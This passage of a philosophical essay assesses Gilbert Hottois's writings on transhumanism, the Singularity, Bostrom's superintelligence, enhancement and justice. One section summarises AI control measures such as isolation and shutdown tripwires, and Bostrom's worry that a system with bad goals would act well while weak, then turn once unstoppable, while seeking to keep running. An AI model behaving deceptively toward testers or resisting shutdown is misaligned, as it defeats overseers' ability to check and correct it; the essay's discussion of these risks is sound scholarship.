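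Vinge's unpredictable future has something in common with Hottois's own "black transcendence". But Vinge gives it a date, and Good's reasoning doesn't establish when the first such machine will arrive or guarantee an explosion afterwards. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and progress would slow if the difficulty rose faster than the machines' ability.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil tried to predict when the Singularity would happen. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that people use each generation of technology to make the next, so information technology improves exponentially. From trends such as the falling price of computation, he predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029. He put the Singularity in 2045, when the non-biological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence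 in 2005.

Two obvious objections are that cheap computation isn't a mind and that exponential trends usually end. Kurzweil responds to both. He expects detailed brain scans to reveal how to organise the computation, and he argues that when one technology reached its limits in the past, another replaced it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. The second answer describes past computing well enough, but it doesn't guarantee that another replacement will follow.

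Kurzweil's optimism depends on people becoming part of the superior intelligence, which would leave them no reason to fear it. Calheiros (2019), in *Aspirations métaphysiques et attentes eschatologiques chez les transhumanistes*, explains that for Kurzweil the Singularity is the moment when human life fuses irreversibly with technology. Calheiros finds this hope strange because transhumanists are strong individualists who want more control over their lives, yet many of them imagine uploading their minds and joining a single global consciousness.

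Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, the last of which is the universe "waking up". Hottois presumably had such ideas in mind when he included a heading on religion and materialism in his pages on Kurzweil. Calheiros compares the scheme with Teilhard de Chardin's Omega Point, the divine goal of evolution, and argues against Hottois that Teilhard did influence the movement. As partly indirect evidence, she notes that Kurzweil calls the Singularity an essentially spiritual undertaking and cites the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, who had drawn on Teilhard.

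But Hottois had already conceded in the 2015 lecture that transhumanism has a "techno-mystical" tendency, though he thought it generally stops short of Teilhard's final step, in which humanity leaves matter behind for a spiritual order. Kurzweil does stop short of that step, since his awakened universe consists of matter that computes. Kammerer (2013), in *Singularité technologique, Singularité théologique*, even argues that an atheist who believes only in the material universe should take seriously the possibility that a god-like being will one day exist, so religious language doesn't prove that an author has abandoned materialism.

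In the same lecture, Hottois called talk of a "near" Singularity "speculations and fantasies", probably with Kurzweil in mind, given the title of Kurzweil's book. He thought that techno-mystical and apocalyptic thinkers, like the philosophers of language before them, hid the stubborn realities of evolution and technique behind symbolic discourse.

The remark about nearness has become harder to defend. AI has advanced very quickly since 2015, and at the end of 2026 Vinge's period still has about four years left. This progress doesn't show that a Singularity is coming, because it can't establish how long machines will go on improving or whether people will lose the ability to follow what they do. Hottois's real concern was whether the forecaster had good grounds for the date, which a correct date would not prove. But "fantasies" is a stronger word than "unproven", and Hottois's preference for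 thinking in millions of years offers little help to people who must decide what to do about machines in the next five years.

### Superintelligence

The chapter has more pages on Bostrom than on Kurzweil. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers several paths to superintelligence: programming it, scanning and simulating a human brain, improving brains biologically, connecting them to computers, and organising people and machines into better networks. He expects the machine routes to lead furthest. Genetic improvement has to wait for children to grow up, and he thinks people can get most of the benefits of a brain implant from an ordinary computer, without surgery. If Bostrom is right, the merger Kurzweil relies on may well come too late.

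Whether one superintelligence would dominate depends largely on how quickly it improves. Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as the effort put into making the system more intelligent, divided by the difficulty of doing so. Once the system does most of this work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence, and if the difficulty stays constant, the growth is exponential. A project that moved from roughly human level to far beyond it in days could gain a decisive advantage before its rivals caught up. If the same transition took decades, several powers would probably develop side by side.

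Bostrom thinks such dominance would be dangerous because a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and most goals would give it reasons to keep running and acquire resources. In his best-known example, a machine built to make paperclips turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips, without any hostility towards people.

Hottois refers in his heading here to "physical and ethical control", which seems to match Bostrom's two kinds of remedy. Engineers can limit what the system can do, for instance by isolating it or installing tripwires that shut it down, or they can try to give it motives that we would welcome. The first remedy may fail against a system cleverer than the people guarding it, and the second requires people to specify values that they have never managed to state precisely. Testing may not help enough either, because a system with bad goals would have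 reason to behave well while it was weak and change course once nobody could stop it. This is awkward for Hottois's view that transhumanist questions need experiments, since an experiment here could give a reassuring result when the danger was greatest.

Hottois had been unimpressed by Bostrom's earlier essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Bostrom argues there that unchecked competition could eliminate activities people value for their own sake, such as art and many kinds of relationship, because they don't help anyone win. To prevent this, he proposes a "singleton", a single power able to control evolution, which could be a democratic world government or a benevolent superintelligent machine. He admits that a singleton might also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

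In the 2013 lecture, Hottois found Bostrom's essay interesting as evidence that an evolutionary outlook leaves room for ethics and politics. Otherwise, he wrote, it offers only "rather trivial" ideas in more or less new words, aided by an equally banal science-fictional imagination. Hottois (2010) had defended science fiction as a complex form of thought experiment in *De l’intérêt de la sf pour les débats autour des technosciences*, so his complaint was not about the genre itself. He evidently thought Bostrom's essay was a poor example of it. But he gives no argument against the claim that competition could destroy what we value, which could be correct even if it is unoriginal.

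The last of Bostrom's proposals to have its own heading in the book is the principle of differential technological development, which holds that people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that could end humanity, and speed up the ones that protect against such dangers. The reasoning starts from the conjecture, which Hottois quoted in a 2013 footnote, that as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible. If so, people cannot abandon a dangerous technology for good, but research funding can still affect which capabilities arrive first. It would be better, for example, to know how to control a superintelligence before anyone can build one.

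Vinge's point about competition is a problem for the half of the principle that concerns slowing down dangerous technologies, since whoever slows down alone may lose the lead. The other half is less vulnerable, because a country can fund protective research without waiting for its rivals to agree. But both halves require telling protective technologies from dangerous ones in advance. Bostrom gives an example where this is difficult. Research on simulating whole brains might look like a route to a more human and manageable intelligence, but partial results could help engineers build brain-inspired machines that are neither. Hottois's 1984 arguments make the difficulty more general, because if people can't foresee what today's research will lead to, they often won't know which technology to slow down.

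## What does he defend, and is it a middle path?

By the end of the 2017 book, Hottois holds that deliberate self-modification is humanity's best long-term bet. He draws this conclusion from the premise that people can't foresee where research will lead, which might instead seem a reason for caution and for leaving human beings as they are. The headings of the fourth chapter and the lectures of 2013 and 2015 show most of the steps in his reasoning.

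### From healing to evolution

Hottois starts with what he calls the therapeutic paradigm in medicine, the rule that doctors may restore a normal state but not go beyond it. In the 2013 lecture *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme*, he follows Bostrom's account of how the rule works in practice. Like the European report of 2009, Bostrom objects that healthy people need a diagnosis to get a drug. He adds that researchers can't get money for enhancement as such and have to present it as therapy. Bostrom proposes approving drugs for their effect on well-being as well as on disease.

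Hottois wanted more than a change in drug regulation. In the 2015 lecture, he places the therapeutic paradigm inside a wider one of evolution and improvement. Doctors would still heal, but healing would be one part of a much longer history in which humans change themselves by technical means. He devotes fifteen pages of the book to this move (pp. 122–136) and connects it with a new "Grand Narrative", a story that gives the whole of history a direction, as Christianity and Marxism did, though his has no end point.

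The old paradigm has the advantage that doctors know when to stop. As Hottois admitted in a footnote to the 2013 lecture, a successful therapy ends in a cure, whereas enhancement may never end. Evolution provides no such standard, because natural selection favours whatever reproduces, however cruel or miserable it is. Hottois knew this, and in the same lecture he called the evolution paradigm "dangerous", since people could apply it brutally and produce a barbarous posthuman world. The evolution paradigm therefore removes one objection to enhancement, the appeal to a fixed human nature, but gives no reason to want any particular enhancement.

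Evolutionary theory is more useful as a source of caution. In 2015 Hottois discussed a test proposed by Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg, and the book returns to it on p. 115. Under the test, anyone planning an enhancement should first explain why natural selection has not already produced it. Sometimes the environment has changed, as with genes for storing fat, which helped people survive famines and now make them obese. Sometimes we want things that selection did not favour, such as compassion for everyone. And some enhancements are beyond biology, such as a titanium skeleton, which no animal can grow. If none of these explanations fits, the improvement may well have a hidden drawback. The Japanese bioethicist Ryuichi Ida appeals to the harmony of nature to argue against enhancement. The test keeps something of this idea, because it treats the results of natural selection as evidence,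 though not as binding.

### A right and a duty

In a heading on p. 106, Hottois calls enhancement "a right and a duty of the individual", but Deprez reports it as an individual right and a collective duty. A collective duty would fall mainly on governments, while an individual duty could become a reason to blame people who decline enhancement.

The 2013 lecture contains support for both readings. Bostrom distinguishes a negative right to cognitive enhancement, which means nobody may forbid it, from a positive right to public help in getting it. He leaves each society to decide on the positive right. The British philosopher John Harris goes further and thinks enhancement is at least a moral duty, because we ought to make the world a better place. Harris thinks the state should encourage enhancement but neither forbid nor impose it.

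People can have a duty and still be free to refuse it. Many believe, for example, that they ought to give to charity and that nobody should force them to. In a sentence that Loute (2026) quotes in *Critique de l’éthique au futur*, Hottois says that transhumanist morality recommends indefinite improvement, but that transhumanist "metamorality" puts individual freedom first (p. 102). By "metamorality" he apparently means the rules for living with people who have other moralities.

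This works better for adults than for children. Harris includes the freedom to choose for one's children, and a child cannot refuse genes that its parents picked before it was born. Hottois reports the condition that parents' choices must not directly harm others, including children, but this does not rule out a harmless choice that the child may later resent.

According to Deprez, Hottois thinks that we have an ethical duty to fight death as well as suffering, and that the wish for "amortality" follows from our natural desire to go on existing. An amortal person would not die of disease or old age but could still die in an accident. The natural desire explains why people would want amortality, but not why they ought to want it.

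### Who counts morally?

Hottois also wanted people to extend moral concern beyond their own species. In 2015 he wrote that this concern should depend on empirical evidence of qualities such as sensitivity, the capacity to suffer, rational behaviour and consciousness. In the 2013 lecture he drew on Julian Savulescu, who compares preference for one's own species to racism and sexism. On this approach, Hottois said, we should grant dignity to great apes and dolphins, and to any posthumans or artificial intelligences that have the relevant qualities.

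The American transhumanist James Hughes turns this into a political programme, a democracy of persons rather than humans. He ranks great apes at the same level as young children and adults with dementia. Hottois mentions the ranking in a footnote without comment, though it needed one. Ranking beings this way can lower the status of some humans, whereas the older humanism that Hottois considered partly obsolete protected people with dementia simply because they were human. Savulescu acknowledges a similar problem at the top of the scale when he asks in a title, "what do we owe the gods?" If moral status rose with ability, enhanced people would count for more than the rest of us. Hottois could avoid both results by saying that any one of his qualities is enough for full status, but that would give mice full status too.

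The demand for evidence is harder to meet in the case of machines. Rational behaviour is easy to observe in a program, but feeling is not. A program that imitated suffering well might pass a test that a program suffering silently would fail.

### Four futures and a bet

The argument for the bet begins with four possible futures for humanity, which Bostrom describes in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and Hottois sets out in both lectures. Humanity may become extinct. Civilisation may collapse and recover repeatedly. Biological, technical and social development may level off permanently. Or humans may go on enhancing themselves until they become posthuman.

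Bostrom thinks that the second and third futures become less likely the further ahead one looks, because both require civilisation to stay within a narrow range of development. If humanity has a 1% chance each century of leaving this range for good, by dying out or becoming posthuman, the chance that it is still there after *n* centuries is 0.99 to the power *n*. That is about 37% after ten thousand years and about 0.004% after a hundred thousand. A smaller constant chance of leaving gives the same result later, and only a chance that keeps shrinking fast enough avoids it. Bostrom allows that a very stable political system with great powers of surveillance might preserve a plateau for longer.

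Discussing extinction and posthuman evolution in 2015, Hottois called the reflective version of trans/posthumanism a "rational and voluntarist pessimism" and "the least bad choice for the future of our civilisation". He cited Mark Walker, who in the title of an essay calls transhumanism "the best bet" for preventing civilisation's extinction. The corresponding section of the book is headed "The least risky hypothesis" (p. 133). On p. 286, in a passage that Missa quotes, Hottois supposes that "ethically conscious" anthropotechnics, the technical modification of human beings, is "the best bet" in the long run for the species and its descendants.

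The conclusion does not follow from the forecast alone. Even if humans must eventually change or die out, trying to change now might not make extinction less likely, and might make it more likely, since technology is among the causes of extinction that Bostrom considers. A civilisation with a hundred thousand years ahead of it could take a few thousand of them to learn first. Hottois's argument also requires the posthuman future to be worth having. The words "ethically conscious" are meant to ensure this, but they restrict the bet to a good version of self-modification, and the fair comparison would then be with an equally well-run attempt to stay human for a very long time.

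The words "and its descendants" are also important, because the bet appeals only to people who also care about humanity's successors, however little those successors resemble us. According to Missa, Hottois had since his thesis associated technoscience with the end of man, through either mutation or annihilation. Both are losses for someone who cares about *Homo sapiens* as such.

The argument does support a weaker conclusion, that anyone who wants to ban self-modification forever is betting on a standstill, which probably can't last. This is a good reply to a permanent ban, but it settles very little about the next few decades. In a footnote to the 2013 lecture, Hottois also pointed out that Bostrom had left out a mixed future in which the species spreads through space and splits, so that humans, transhumans and several kinds of posthumans exist at once. That would suit Hottois's pluralism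 better than one bet for everybody.

Loute objects that the Grand Narrative is less open than Hottois supposes. Hottois presents it as a bet or hypothesis that assumes no particular idea of the good life, but Loute thinks it relies on Bostrom's conjecture that continuing research will eventually deliver every important capability. He argues that this treats possibilities as inevitable, and cites the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who holds that engineers could always have developed other workable technologies. The objection is only partly convincing, because the conjecture depends on research continuing, which extinction or collapse would prevent, and concerns capabilities that several different technologies might provide.

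Loute has a better point when he says that Hottois cuts himself off from ethical problems that already arise in laboratories. He exaggerates when he says that concrete technical objects are absent, since Hottois discusses Stelarc's grafted ear and Warwick's chip. But promises about enhancement help companies and researchers attract money now, and a bet on the very distant future doesn't help anyone decide which of them to fund.

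### A larger humanism

In 2015 Hottois wrote that people should pursue improvement "with the greatest prudence" and keep certain values of the older humanisms: individual freedom, pluralism and tolerance, empathy and solidarity, equality and justice, and hope without dogma. He did not expect evolution or the technosciences to supply these values. He said the values should guide the technosciences and also be open to scientific examination.

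Hottois changed his name for the position he defends from "trans/posthumanism" to "transhumanism". In the 2015 lecture, "trans/posthumanism" is a religious and secular humanism that can absorb technoscientific revolutions and take in the immense timescale of evolution, whereas older humanisms were limited to history. On p. 302 of the book, in a passage Missa quotes, nearly the same sentence begins with "transhumanism". The change makes sense because posthumanists such as Hayles attack the humanist idea of the person and would hardly want their view to be called an enlarged humanism. Hottois even hyphenates the heading of this last section, "Trans-Humanisme".

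Hottois had already written in the 2013 lecture that transhumanism "properly understood" is progressive humanism. That qualification rules out counterexamples, since any transhumanist who lacks humanist values has, by definition, misunderstood transhumanism. The claim is therefore poor evidence of what the movement was, though it does describe what Hottois wanted it to become.

### Who would get it first?

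Hottois's list includes both freedom and equality, and transhumanists disagree about what to do when they conflict. Libertarians want the state to interfere as little as possible. In the sixth chapter, Hottois asks whether Robert Nozick, the American philosopher who defended a minimal state, offers a political philosophy suited to transhumanism (p. 161). He spends three pages on Nozick and more than twenty on justice and democratic transhumanism.

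Hughes, who was a director of the World Transhumanist Association, belongs to the technoprogressives, who want a democratic state to regulate enhancement and distribute it. Hottois explains in the 2013 lecture that Hughes thinks social democracies, including Belgium, reconcile freedom, solidarity and equality fairly well. The state would decide which enhancements everyone should be able to get and which it could leave to the market. Hughes also warns that democracies that ban the research would give authoritarian states a dangerous advantage. Deprez thinks that Hottois "seems to adhere" to technoprogressivism.

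Transhumanists admit that the rich would benefit first, but reply that new technologies usually start this way. Harris's examples include glasses, watches, telephones and computers, which all became common later. In 2015 Hottois added that technologies spread this way only if both the market and democratic politics encourage it. In *From Chance to Choice* (2000), which Hottois discusses in the 2013 lecture, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and three co-authors argue from justice. Societies already try to compensate people for the "social lottery" of birth, but the "natural lottery" distributes talents and diseases just as unfairly. If geneticists learned to correct it, a ban would leave the unfairness in place. Buchanan and his co-authors would accept a temporary rise in inequality if the state worked to widen access.

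But a much better memory, unlike a telephone, might give its first owners a lasting lead over everyone else. Deprez points out that the rich could use greater intelligence to gain still more money and status. They could then buy the next enhancement, and there would always be one, since Hottois defines enhancement as having no final stage. The poor might become better off in every generation without ever catching up.

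The philosopher Christine Overall puts the burden of proof on supporters of enhancement, who must show that access can be arranged without further marginalizing disadvantaged groups. Hottois reports that many transhumanists agree with her in principle, but they do not see how to meet the demand immediately and deny that it justifies banning research indefinitely. Harris compares enhancement to organ transplants, which nobody would forbid merely because there are too few organs. This is a fair reply to a ban, but an enhancement, unlike a new kidney, could help someone beat other candidates for a job.

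### Can anyone really refuse?

Deprez's main political objection is that where people must compete for jobs, the freedom not to enhance oneself may be purely formal. People would have to keep enhancing themselves or lose their place. Enhancement for all, the usual transhumanist answer to inequality, makes this worse, because anyone who declined would be competing against an enhanced population.

Hottois's texts allow several replies. In the 2013 lecture he notes that transhumanists prefer "intrinsic" enhancements, such as better health, to "positional" ones, such as height, whose benefit depends on other people not having them. A government could support the first kind and discourage the second. But the enhancements that matter most at work are both intrinsic and positional. A good memory, for example, is worth having for its own sake and also helps people win promotions.

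Deprez is not quite fair in saying that transhumanists seriously overlook competition. Bostrom treats it as the main danger in his essay on human evolution, which Hottois found trivial. The 2009 European report that Hottois admired also warns against treating only the individual when society is partly at fault.

Hottois could also reply that the problem is old. On his view language and schooling are techniques too, and hardly anyone in a modern economy is free to remain illiterate, yet few people regard literacy as oppression. But learning to read involves no surgery or drugs, and pressure from an employer to accept a physical risk is more serious. A law could forbid employers to demand enhancement, but it could hardly stop them from preferring people who work better. A decent life for people who lose the competition would make refusal a real choice, so Hottois's condition of solidarity matters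 more here than his condition of freedom. Hughes's social democracy could provide such a life, but Hottois doesn't work out how in either lecture.

### Was he a transhumanist?

In his lecture *La technoscience*, subtitled "between technophobia and technophilia", Hottois recalls three attitudes to technique that the philosopher Pierre Ducassé described as inadequate in the 1950s: hostility, love, and indifference. Ducassé thought technophilia was outside philosophy altogether, because it assumes that every problem has a technical solution. Hottois evidently wanted to avoid all three attitudes.

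Hottois took a middle path on regulation, between a ban and laissez-faire, but he took a side on whether people should enhance themselves at all. At the end of the 2013 lecture, he states his "conviction" that the risks, though very considerable, do not justify rejecting enhancement or the transhumanist idea. He argues for this position carefully, but it still puts him in opposition to Sandel and the President's Council.

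Hottois's disclaimer on p. 286 is weaker than it looks. Randriamananjanahary quotes it as "thinking does not mean adhering", and Loute as "taking seriously does not mean adhering". Loute's wording fits better, because the preceding sentence is about ideas that philosophers should take seriously. In both versions, Hottois adds that the task includes taking a nuanced position, and he takes one on the same page, where he makes his bet.

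Randriamananjanahary praises Hottois for standing above the debate. Deprez observes that Hottois never declares himself a transhumanist but clearly sympathises, though later in the same review Deprez writes of "his transhumanism". Missa calls Hottois a transhumanist thinker because of the bet, and says that he remained a transhumanist philosopher from adolescence to his last breath. Calling him a transhumanist thinker is reasonable, since he fits his own working definition of transhumanism. The claim that he was one from adolescence is too strong for someone who learned of the movement only around 2002 and ended his thesis by denying any "exaltation".

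André Liboire Tsala Mbani wrote a book about Hottois, *Gilbert Hottois et l'ontologie humaine* (L'Harmattan, 2020). According to the bookseller Lavoisier's summary (2020), Tsala Mbani thinks that trans/posthumanist ideologies are enslaving human nature, and that Hottois came to support them in his "second scientific life". Tsala Mbani calls the attempt to overcome finitude an "absolute peril" and wants biopolitical regulation to preserve the "idea of man". This last phrase recalls the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that we have a duty to ensure that human beings go on existing.

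Hottois also accepted regulation, but to keep people safe and treat them fairly, not to preserve one idea of what people are. Tsala Mbani is right that Hottois was willing to see humanity become something else. The charge of ideology is harder to sustain, because Hottois promised no result by any date and called his own position a bet. The word "ideology" fits his position only in the sense he applied to Julian Huxley, a set of beliefs that remain open to revision.
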